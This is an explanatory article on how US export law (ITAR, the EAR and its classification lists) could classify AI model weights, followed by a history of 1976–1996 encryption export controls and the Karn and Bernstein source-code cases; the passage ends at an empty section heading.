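# Munition, Dual-Use Item or Publication: How Export Law Classifies AI Model Weights

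## The three legal categories and how an item is placed in one

Export controls are government rules on what people may send abroad or share with foreign persons at home. In the United States, they cover goods such as rifles and machine tools, as well as software and technical information. Since 2025, the government has tried in more than one way to apply them to model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights, along with the model's architecture and code, can run the model without having paid to train it.

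US export law can classify AI model weights as a munition, a dual-use item or published material. The State Department controls munitions. The Commerce Department controls dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or other security uses. Published material is mostly outside the control of either department. Each category has different duties, penalties and routes to court. Commerce created a dual-use classification for the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it on November 19, 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce took a much blunter step in June 2026, when it ordered the AI developer Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could have access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends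 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic answered that it could not screen out foreign users at short notice, and switched the models off for everyone.

### A file in a law built for goods

Congress and the agencies built export control around physical goods. When a seller ships a crate abroad, an officer can open it at the port, and the seller no longer has it. None of this is true of a file of weights. The developer sends a copy abroad over a network and keeps the original, and the recipient can make more copies. A foreign engineer visiting a California office can obtain the file's contents by inspecting it there, without anything crossing a border. A customer in Toronto can also use a model every day while its weights stay on a server in Virginia.

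The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use and other items. It has amended them more than once to address digital files. Its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) updated the controls on technology and software stored or sent electronically, including through cloud computing. One of that year's changes appears in BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR. Under it, sending unclassified software abroad or storing it there is not an export if the owner encrypts it end to end to a stated standard, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A developer can therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Ireland without exporting them. The exemption covers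 only sending, taking and storing, so it does not extend to running the model there, which requires decrypting the weights.

### Munitions, dual-use items and published material

Section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act authorizes the munitions regime. The State Department runs it through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which include the US Munitions List (USML) of controlled items. State decides what goes on the list and the Defense Department must concur, according to the ITAR text reproduced by the legal database Lexaris.

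Anything on the U.S. Munitions List is a "defense article", and so is the technical data that the list designates. The definition, quoted in Stony Brook University's *Where are complete versions of the ITAR and USML available?*, includes technical data "recorded or stored in any physical form", so a hard drive can qualify. *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines technical data as information required to design, produce, operate, repair or modify a defense article. The copy of the same section on CustomsMobile, a site for customs rules, has a separate clause that covers software "directly related to defense articles". It excludes general scientific principles taught in schools and information in the public domain.

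Classification as a munition depends on a link to something on the Munitions List. Weights trained to guide a listed missile would plausibly have such a link, but a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious one, however capable it is. However, eCFR's *§ 120.3 Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* says the State Department can designate a new article if it meets the criteria of a Munitions List entry or provides equivalent performance capabilities.

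The dual-use regime covers more items than the munitions regime and restricts most of them less. It is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, explains that the Act authorizes the President to regulate exports, directs the President to do so mainly through Commerce, and lets Commerce keep a list of controlled items and require licenses for them. That list is the Commerce Control List (CCL).

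An item can be subject to the EAR without being on the list. Under Part 734, the Bureau of Industry and Security claims jurisdiction over every item in the United States and every US-origin item anywhere, apart from a set of exclusions. It also claims foreign-made items with enough controlled US content (more than 25 percent of the value for most destinations, 10 percent for a few) and, under the foreign direct product rule, certain items made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. A pencil in Ohio is subject to the EAR, but that does not mean anyone needs a license to mail it to France. The regulations include a warning not to confuse jurisdiction with license requirements.

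Published material is a category only because it falls outside the other two. The EAR exclude published technology and software, along with the results of fundamental research, the contents of patents, and what universities teach in catalog courses. Someone who deals only in such material has no obligations under the EAR, including licensing and filing, but other laws still apply. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* warns that sending even public information to a sanctioned country may require a license.

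### The order of review

Exporters have to check the control lists in a fixed order rather than choose a category. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774—Commerce Control List Order of Review* sets that order, which starts with the State Department's Munitions List. If the Munitions List describes an item, the item is a defense article and the exporter does not go on to the Commerce Control List. According to the ITAR text on CustomsMobile, a Munitions List entry can describe an item by naming it or through a catch-all paragraph for things "specially designed" for something else on the list.

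When it is unclear whether the U.S. Munitions List covers an item, the owner can file Form DS-4076, and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls will decide under the procedure in eCFR's *§ 120.12 Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*. BIS will classify an item within its own list on request, but under Part 734 nobody may rely on that classification as a finding that the item falls under Commerce's jurisdiction.

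The test for publication is not one of the supplement's numbered steps, because the supplement applies only to items "subject to the EAR" and published software is not subject to the EAR. An exporter with a file that anyone can download should therefore check the published exclusion before consulting the Commerce list, and may be able to stop there. Under the munitions rules, the corresponding check is part of the definition of technical data.

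For an item that is neither a munition nor published, the exporter then works through six steps:

1. Look at the item's general characteristics to find the right category of the CCL, from 0 to 9.
2. Find the product group within the category, from A to E.
3. Check whether a "600 series" or "9x515" entry names the item. These entries cover military items, and spacecraft and related items, most of which used to be on the Munitions List, and they take priority over all the others.
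4. Check the catch-all paragraphs of those same entries.
5. Failing that, go through the remaining entries in the product group one by one.
6. If no entry in any category describes the item, it is EAR99, the residual class.

Step 4 depends on the phrase "specially designed", which has a two-part definition in *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The first part covers an item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance or function that the entry describes. It also covers any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed item. The second part releases some of these, including software developed for general purposes with no particular product in mind, if documents from the time of development show this. BIS illustrates the first part with a garage door opener. Someone could use its encoded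 signal to set off an explosive charge, but nothing in its design makes it especially good at that, so it is not "specially designed" as a detonating device. The developer of a general-purpose model would want to make the same argument, and to have the documents that the second part requires.

Goods and software classified as EAR99 can usually be exported without a license, but the exporter may still need one for a prohibited end user, end use or destination. Model weights now fall into EAR99 if no other entry describes them, because the one entry written for them is gone.

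### Reading a classification number

Each entry on the Commerce list has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). For example, 9A610 is the entry for military aircraft that are not on the Munitions List.

| Character | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 9 | The category: propulsion systems, space vehicles and related equipment |
| A | The product group: equipment, assemblies and components |
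| 6 | A munitions entry on the Commerce list (the "600 series") |
| 10 | The number of the entry within that series |

A letter after a period narrows the classification further. Paragraph 9A610.a covers the aircraft, and 9A610.x is a catch-all for parts specially designed for them.

The other categories run from nuclear materials (0) through electronics (3), computers (4) and telecommunications and information security (5) to marine items (8). The other product groups are test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). The letter can have significant legal consequences. BIS numbered its entry for model weights 4E091, which placed them in the computer category and classified them as technology rather than software.

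An exporter needs more than the number to know whether to apply for a license. Each entry also has one or more reasons for control, such as national security, regional stability or anti-terrorism. The exporter checks these against the destination in a table called the Commerce Country Chart, as the University of Montana explains in its glossary of export terms. If the chart shows a license requirement, a license exception, which is a standing permission to export under set conditions, may still lift it.

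### Technology, software and the act of exporting

In August 2026 Part 772 defined technology as information "necessary for" developing, producing, using, operating, installing or repairing an item. The information can take any form, and the examples include blueprints, formulae, tables and "models". The word "models" does not help classify AI, because it has been in the definition since at least 1996, as Mayer Brown points out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mostly about chips in foreign data centers, amended Parts 734, 772 and 774 in November 2026.

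The EAR glossary, like the statute, uses "necessary" in its definition of technology, not "required" as Mayer Brown writes. "Required" is a separate, narrower term that BIS uses for the part of a technology that an entry controls. In the glossary's example, the list controls a product that runs at 400 MHz or more. Techniques A, B and C together get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets it to 400. Only D and E are "required" technology, because only they are peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled speed.

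Software is one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A program is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" in a form that a computer can execute or that can be converted into one. Source code, the version programmers write, is "a convenient expression of one or more processes". A programming system compiles it into object code, which a computer can run.

Weights do not fit any of these definitions well. They are numbers rather than instructions, and nobody writes or compiles them, but a program that runs a model is useless without them. Under a note in Part 734, information that does not meet the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR. If weights counted as information but as neither technology nor software, Commerce could not control them under the EAR, even if their owner kept them secret.

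"Export" has two main meanings in Part 734. The ordinary meaning is a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", which includes an upload. The second, called a deemed export, is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The regulations treat this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian citizen who has since become a permanent resident of Canada reads controlled source code in Seattle, the release counts as an export to Canada.

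Under the same part, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. On its face, this does not describe a foreign customer who types questions into a hosted model and gets answers. The government took the opposite position in June 2026, which Mayer Brown calls novel.

The deemed-export definition expressly excludes object code ("but not object code"). A company can therefore give a compiled program to a foreign employee in its US office without exporting it, though emailing the same program to that employee's home country is an export. This exclusion may be the most important line in the part for an AI developer with foreign employees. The deemed-export rule does not apply to weights if they are object code, but if they are controlled technology, every foreign engineer who can open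 the file must be from a country for which no license is required, or be covered by a license or exception.

However, passing on a password or decryption key needs the same authorization as passing on the software it protects, if the person doing so knows that an unauthorized release will follow. BIS counts object code as software for this purpose. The ITAR are stricter still. Their deemed-export rule covers technical data, and the clause that includes software in technical data does not distinguish source code from object code.

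### "Published" and "public domain"

Neither regime controls public information, but the University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* notes that the two differ in how information may become public.

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* gives the EAR definition. Unclassified technology or software is published once someone has "made [it] available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The examples are introduced by "such as", so the list is open. They include subscriptions, libraries, open conferences and "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public". The definition also covers some material that is not yet public, such as a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that an author sends to foreign co-authors, journal editors or conference organizers with the intention of making it public if accepted. None of this requires government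 approval first. A download whose terms forbid the recipient to pass the file on may not qualify, because those terms restrict further dissemination.

BIS has made two exceptions to the exclusion for published material. Published encryption software stays subject to the EAR unless it meets extra conditions, a rule left over from the years before 1996, when encryption was classified as a munition. Files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a firearm also stay subject to the EAR. As of August 2026, there was no such exception for model weights.

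The ITAR version, section 120.34, covers information that is "published and which is generally accessible or available to the public" through particular channels, starting with newsstands and bookstores. The channel closest to an internet posting is public release in any form "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency", as NASA's slide deck *ITAR Definitions* words it. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* also lists openly accessible websites, but its summary is about information that is already published. A developer who first releases dual-use weights by posting them for anyone to take removes them from the EAR, but one who first releases technical data this way without approval cannot count on having moved it into the public domain and may have exported it to everyone.

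The two texts also differ in what they exclude. Section 734.7 refers to "technology" and "software", while the ITAR definition refers only to "information", which the ITAR elsewhere treats as distinct from software.

### Controls without the usual rulemaking

Adding an entry to the Commerce list normally takes a published rule with technical parameters, and drafting one is slow. Commerce has quicker instruments.

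The quickest way to impose a license requirement is an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a license for specified transactions. Several provisions of the EAR allow such letters. The one that Commerce cited to Anthropic, section 744.22(b), applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in countries that include China and Russia. BIS can send the letter even if it has not listed the item. The letter binds only its recipient, so it does not restrict a competitor with an equivalent product.

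Commerce also cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which, according to Mayer Brown, authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Control under this section is based on the technology itself, not on a risk of diversion to particular users.

The 0Y521 series is a holding category on the Commerce list. The Y stands for any product-group letter, so software goes into 0D521 and technology into 0E521. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the series for items that no other entry covers while it decides whether they should have a permanent one. Under BIS's *Part 774*, Commerce can add an item only if Defense and State agree and Commerce finds that the item provides "at least a significant military or intelligence advantage to the United States" or warrants control for foreign policy reasons. An entry can describe the item by model number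 or more broadly, and need not be specific to one company. Mayer Brown suggests this route for AI models, since a public entry would at least let every developer see the government's thresholds.

The State Department is less able to act quickly. It can determine that the Munitions List already covers an item, but the ITAR require an amendment under the Arms Export Control Act to change the list's scope.

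A letter under section 744.22(b) or a 0Y521 entry can apply only to an item that is subject to the EAR, so neither would cover weights once their developer has published them without restriction.

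## Encryption as a munition, 1976 to 1996

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the two decades after Congress passed the Arms Export Control Act in 1976, US export law treated encryption software as a munition. At the end of 1996, President Bill Clinton moved most encryption products to the Commerce Control List, but the Commerce Department wrote special rules for encryption that kept most of the old restrictions.

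### Why encryption was on the Munitions List

According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), advanced cryptography in the United States belonged largely to the National Security Agency (NSA) until the 1970s. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own. The Council's committee had 16 members, 13 of them with security clearances, and its report is the fullest account of the controls just before they changed.

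Category XIII of the US Munitions List covered auxiliary military equipment. Paragraph (b) included cryptographic devices and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information or information systems", which described much civilian software. The buyer's purpose made no difference, because the list was for items that the government regarded as "inherently military in character".

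Treating encryption as a munition fit poorly with the government's domestic policy. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an algorithm with a 56-bit key, for its own unclassified data and recommended it to businesses. A company could sell a DES product to anyone in the United States but needed the State Department's approval to sell the same product to a French manufacturer. The stated purposes of the Arms Export Control Act, which the National Research Council reprints, concern arms races, military alliances and weapons sales, and commercial software doesn't fit any of them well.

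The government controlled encryption exports to protect its intelligence gathering, because the NSA could read fewer messages if foreign governments and companies encrypted them well. The National Research Council concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government watch and influence what companies were building. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose some access in the long run whatever they did.

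### What it meant for a developer

A company that made encryption software had to register with the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls, even if it never meant to export anything. To export, it also needed a license, which the office granted only by specific decision. From 1983, a single license could cover several foreign customers, but the company still had to apply for it before exporting.

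State could take as long as it liked to decide on an application and could refuse on grounds as general as the national interest. It did not always give its reasons, some of which were classified, and applicants could not appeal to an independent body. One company told the National Research Council that it had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, after officials had assured it that approval would be a formality. In another case, a US bank wanted encryption for a branch in China, and State held up the export because of China's human rights record, not because of the NSA's concerns. Encryption was on the same list as weapons, so the same sanctions applied to it. The contract went to a Swiss firm.

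A company could get its product off the Munitions List by obtaining a commodity jurisdiction ruling that it belonged on the Commerce list. This helped because Commerce usually reviewed a product only once, after which the company could sell it widely. But State ruled on each product separately, and when it moved a program to the Commerce list, it usually moved only the object code. The source code, which a foreign programmer could easily modify, generally stayed on the Munitions List.

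Nobody could say with confidence what counted as exporting software over the internet. The committee found no formal answer to whether someone who put a program on a server in Boston had exported it when someone in Berlin downloaded it. The closest thing to an answer was a March 1994 letter in which the State Department indicated that posting a file was acceptable if only users in the United States and Canada could reach it. The department also offered the alternative of a directory whose name changed every few minutes, with the current name displayed beside a notice that the software was for US and Canadian use only. The letter did not bind the department, even toward its recipient.

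### The 40-bit limit

State had begun to loosen the controls in the 1980s. It stopped controlling products that only checked passwords or detected tampering, and it exempted encryption built solely for banking transactions. The concession that mattered most to software companies came in a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. Mass-market programs could move to Commerce's jurisdiction automatically if they used either of two algorithms, RC2 or RC4, with a key of no more than 40 bits.

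The user also must not be able to alter the encryption, and a program containing both algorithms must not run the same data through both. To check a product, State sent the company test data and a key. The company returned the encrypted data, and the product qualified if the result was correct. State first published these terms in its newsletter, *Defense Trade News*, and could change them without public comment.

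A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of someone who tries every key in turn, which is called a brute-force search. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit message in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed the three common key lengths compare as follows:

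| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶, about 72 quadrillion | about 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

On average, the search finds the right key halfway through. A 56-bit key is weaker than its figure suggests, because the search can be split among many machines. About 2,750 of the same computers, costing some $230 million, could try every 56-bit key in a year, so a large government could afford to break DES but a student could not. No budget would have made a 128-bit search practical. Attackers also benefit as computers get faster. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, as the National Research Council assumed, then after 24 years a machine of the same price could search all 56-bit keys as quickly as the original could search all 40-bit keys. Reaching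 that speed for 128-bit keys would take 132 years.

The committee could find no analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and thought the number was probably a political compromise. In the summer of 1995, before the committee reported, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to break a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took eight days.

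The limit also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. Netscape sold Americans and Canadians a boxed version of its browser with 128-bit encryption, but the version it offered for download, which foreigners could also get, had only 40-bit encryption. Most American users had the weaker version because downloading was easier. Other companies found it cheaper to make one product for every market, and that product had to pass export review.

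### PGP and the printed book

Companies could accept the 40-bit limit and sell a weaker product, but Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer, wanted people to have strong encryption for free. He wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email, and gave it to friends. In June 1991, someone else posted it to USENET, a worldwide system of discussion groups, and copies spread abroad.

By 1993 Zimmermann was the target of a criminal investigation into whether he had broken the export laws. Charles Arthur in *The Independent* put the maximum sentence at 51 months. The case would have tested whether releasing software in the United States, on a network that foreigners also used, was an export of munitions, and if so, who had exported them. Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the internet, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*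 (1996).

No court decided the question. The US Attorney's office in San Jose closed the investigation without charges on January 11, 1996, and Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois (1996), published the prosecutor's two-sentence letter in *News Release*. The prosecutor, William Keane, gave no reasons, but he told the *Wall Street Journal*, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export." Declan McCullagh (1996) forwarded the remark to a cryptography mailing list in *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*.

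While the investigation was still open, MIT Press published *PGP Source Code and Internals* (1995), a printed book of the program's complete source code, according to the technology site phreak-fm (2026). It was printed because the government treated code on paper differently from code on disk. The State Department had ruled that *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes working source code, could be exported freely, but that a disk containing the same code could not. Philip Karn, who had applied for the ruling, challenged the decision on the disk in court. Anyone abroad with such a book could type or scan the pages and compile the program, so no disk had to be exported.

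Cryptographers ridiculed the distinction between printed code and code on disk. The National Research Council saw some reason for it. Typing in the code takes effort and introduces errors, which makes it one more obstacle for an adversary, and a government that allowed the export of Schneier's disk would have found it hard to refuse the next one. The committee also suggested that officials were really worried about how widely PGP could spread, since two copies of a good encryption program abroad were no threat but 20 million might be. Even so, it thought the rules looked "manifestly ridiculous" when pushed this far.

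### Relief in exchange for access to keys

From 1993 the government was willing to accept stronger encryption if it could get access to the keys. On April 16 of that year the White House announced what became known as the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. A copy of each chip's key would be held in escrow so that investigators with legal authority could obtain it and listen in. Nearly all the written comments on the proposed standard opposed it, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994.

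The administration then applied the same idea to export controls. In August 1995 it offered to move software with keys of up to 64 bits to the Commerce list if the keys were "properly escrowed".

The National Research Council's report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, came out during this argument, with a prepublication copy dated May 30, 1996. The committee found that the controls had worked to some extent. Because American companies dominated the software market and few foreign companies sold general-purpose products with built-in encryption, restricting US products had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. But a survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 cryptography products around the world by March 1996, and the committee believed that widespread private use was inevitable. The controls were also leaving American companies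 less secure and giving foreign competitors an opportunity.

The committee recommended that the government relax the controls progressively but not abolish them. Products using 56-bit DES should qualify automatically for the Commerce list, with no escrow requirement, though their makers would have to give the government full technical specifications in confidence. Approved companies could obtain stronger products if they agreed to hand over decrypted information in response to a lawful request. The committee wanted some encryption to stay on the Munitions List because it considered cryptography a particularly critical military technology with few substitutes.

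On October 1, 1996, the administration responded with a plan to move nearly all non-military encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department, which went further than the committee had recommended. The plan loosened controls on software less than the committee wanted, however. A company could export 56-bit products under a new standing permission only if it promised to develop or sell products with "key recovery", a broad term for systems that let the government obtain the key or the decrypted text.

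### Executive Order 13026 and the change of list

Clinton signed Executive Order 13026 on November 15, 1996. The order relied on the President's emergency economic powers because Congress had let the Export Administration Act, which had authorized the Commerce Department's export controls, expire in August 1994 (Clinton, 1996, *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Encryption Products Export Controls*).

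*Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy* (Clinton, 1996), issued the same day, set out the detailed instructions and gave three reasons for the transfer: civilian use of encryption was growing, the market was valuable to US companies, and Commerce could now control these products without compromising national security. The transfer therefore depended on the new controls being strict. If Congress passed a new export statute and officials found that it did not allow adequate controls, encryption was to return to the Munitions List where the law permitted.

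Two parallel rules carried out the transfer on December 30, 1996. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) narrowed Category XIII(b) to military code-breaking systems and encryption built or altered specifically for military use, including command and intelligence systems. State wrote of the items being transferred, "This decision does not result in the decontrol of any of these items."

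The Commerce half was the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by the agency that is now BIS. It put encryption equipment in ECCN 5A002, software in 5D002 and technology in 5E002, and added a new reason for control, "EI", for encryption items that had come over from the Munitions List. An EI item needed a license for every destination except Canada. There were three ways to avoid applying for one each time:

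- **Weak mass-market software.** Commerce could release a program from EI controls after a single review. For 40-bit RC2 and RC4 products this took seven working days, on almost the same technical conditions that State had set in 1992.
- **Key-recovery products.** These qualified for a new license exception, KMI, after one review. The encryption had to be inoperable until officials could recover the key without the user's knowledge, and an approved agent had to produce the key within two hours of a lawful request.
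- **56-bit products without key recovery.** These also qualified for KMI, but only until the end of 1998. The company had to submit a plan for moving to key recovery and report progress every six months to keep its eligibility.

Commerce decided everything else case by case, and the Justice Department gained a say in the decisions. Three days after the order, *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996), from the civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology, had already objected that exports were still controlled and that key recovery would create a worldwide surveillance system without privacy safeguards.

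### The restrictions that moved with the software

The Bureau of Export Administration denied EI software the exclusions for published material, fundamental research and university teaching, and the software stayed subject to the EAR "even when publicly available". The bureau had already done the same to key-escrow software in a rule printed in the Federal Register (1996) on December 13. The denial covered only software, so a program implementing an algorithm was subject to the EAR although a published paper describing the algorithm was not.

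In a memorandum, President Clinton directed the Commerce Department to treat encryption source code as a product rather than as technical data, because the government controlled it for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it might convey. By this reasoning, a program is more like a machine than a text, and someone could make the same argument about model weights.

Commerce also settled the old question of whether posting software online was an export. Making EI software available on a site that people abroad could reach counted as an export unless the person posting it took adequate precautions. An acceptable system had to check that every computer requesting the file was in the United States, warn the recipient about the export rules and obtain an acknowledgment. Other precautions needed written approval.

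Several smaller provisions closed other ways around the controls. Foreign products containing US encryption normally remained subject to US rules, however small the American share. Americans needed a license to help foreigners develop such products abroad, although teaching cryptography alone did not count as help. Commerce did not have to consider whether equivalent products were already on sale overseas, which had been one of the industry's main arguments. Clinton's order stated that the facts about foreign availability could not be disclosed to the public or reviewed by a court without exposing classified information.

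The result was a category somewhere between the two lists. The first two columns below draw on the National Research Council's comparison of the lists before the change, and the last column draws on the December rule.

| | Munition | Ordinary dual-use software | EI encryption software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to export | Required in advance | Usually not required in advance | Required except for Canada, unless a review or exception lifted it |
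| Time for a decision | No limit | Up to 120 days | About 40 days |
| Equivalent products abroad | State could consider them | Commerce had to consider them | Commerce did not have to consider them |
| Posting free software online | Unclear | Took it outside the EAR | An export, unless the poster blocked foreign access |

The new rules were looser than those for other software in one respect. The definition of "export" for EI software covered sending it out of the country or transferring it to a foreign embassy or affiliate, but left out the ordinary deemed-export rule, so an American programmer could show encryption source code to a foreign colleague in California without exporting it.

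In November 1996, a free email program with 128-bit keys and no key recovery was a munition, and its developer needed a State Department license to send it to a user in Germany. In January 1997, the same program was a dual-use item. The developer no longer had to register as an arms manufacturer and could expect a faster licensing decision, but would normally still need a license to send the program to Germany because it did not qualify for the KMI license exception. Posting the source code on an open website would have been an unlicensed export.

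The Bureau of Export Administration confirmed that a printed book of encryption source code was not subject to the EAR, while the same code on a diskette or CD-ROM was. The Bureau was still considering how to treat print that a scanner could read, and reserved the option to control that too.

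## The court cases over encryption source code, and the rules that followed, 1994 to 2021

Philip Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger wanted to share encryption source code, and each sued the government over the export rules in the 1990s. None won a final judgment that the rules were unconstitutional. But while their cases were still in the courts, the Commerce Department rewrote the rules so that anyone could post such code online after emailing the government.

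### Karn and the diskette

In 1994, the State Department ruled that the book *Applied Cryptography* could be exported but a diskette of its source code could not. Karn appealed twice within the department, lost the second appeal in June 1995, and sued that September.

In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government on every point. The Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing the designation of an item as a defense article. Karn argued that this bar covered only the writing of the Munitions List, and that a court could still decide whether a particular diskette was on it. Richey called that reading "strained and unreasonable". He added that the statute then in force also barred courts from reviewing the Commerce Department's classifications. An exporter could therefore challenge a classification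 in court only on constitutional grounds.

On the First Amendment, Richey assumed without deciding that source code was speech. He treated the control as content-neutral because the government wanted to keep the diskette from helping foreigners hide their communications, not to suppress any idea it expressed. He then applied the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, the 1968 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards. Under that test, a content-neutral restriction is valid if it is within the government's constitutional power, furthers an important interest, and limits speech no more than that interest requires.

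Karn objected that the control achieved nothing, because foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey declined to examine this objection because he regarded it as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently, since Karn had conceded that the printed code took more time and effort to use than the diskette.

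Karn appealed, but control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department before the appeals court ruled, and in 1997 the court sent the case back. Commerce also refused to release the diskette from export controls. A new judge, Louis Oberdorfer, agreed in February 1999 to hear evidence, as Karn (1999) recorded in *The Applied Cryptography Case*. The rules changed again before the case went any further.

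### Bernstein and the Freedman safeguards

Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in an academic paper, in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and later in English instructions that followed the code line by line. The State Department told him he needed a license to export any of the three. It dropped this requirement for the paper in June 1995, four months after he sued.

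Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly as a political argument against the munitions rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. A one-way hash function turns an input into an output from which nobody can practically recover the input. Bernstein wanted to show that the distinction was absurd, so he designed Snuffle to turn a hash function into an encryption program. His code did not include a hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

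Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech, the first such ruling according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. That December she held the munitions rules unconstitutional, just as the government was replacing them. Bernstein added the Commerce Department to his suit, and in August 1997 Patel held that the department's encryption rules were also an unlawful prior restraint. She barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein or anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, but suspended the order while the government appealed.

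In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the district judge's decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot use source code until someone compiles it, and that having some "direct functionality" does not remove the protection code would otherwise have as expression. She added in a footnote that if function settled the matter, the Supreme Court would have begun *O'Brien*, its draft-card burning case, by asking whether the burning card had kept its owner warm.

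The panel's next objection was to the officials' discretion. They could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and had no more specific criteria to follow. A licensing system for speech can still survive if it has strict procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court had set out three in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, and Fletcher compared the Commerce rules with them:

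1. **Officials may hold up speech only for a short, specified time.** Commerce had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline. An applicant who lost could appeal within the department, which had to answer only "within a reasonable time".
2. **A court must be able to review the decision promptly.** The rules allowed no judicial review at all.
3. **The government must go to court to suppress the speech, and must carry the burden of proof.** Judges disagree about whether this applies to every licensing system. The panel left the question open, because the rules had already failed the other two requirements.

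The government could also have argued that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, the standard two justices had proposed in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, but it did not.

Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and the panel took no position on object code. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to discuss ideas, but thought that most people who export it do so for what it does. He therefore considered exporting it conduct, and thought Bernstein could challenge the rules only as they applied to his own work. In reply, Fletcher relied on declarations Bernstein had submitted from many experts about how cryptographers use source code. The government had submitted nothing to rebut them. Someone who wanted the same protection for a different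 kind of file would need evidence that people use it to communicate.

The ruling never took effect. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that its controls remained in force while it considered a further appeal. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. Commerce issued new rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and in April the court sent the case back to Patel.

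Bernstein argued that even the new rules were too burdensome. Cryptographers still had to send software to the National Security Agency before showing it to foreigners, according to an account of the October 2002 hearing posted to the Politech mailing list. There, a Justice Department lawyer, Tony Coppolino, assured Patel that the government did not want an email each time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) reports that Patel relied on such assurances and ended the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. Bernstein could return to court if the government made a concrete threat to enforce the rules against him.

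### Junger and Corley

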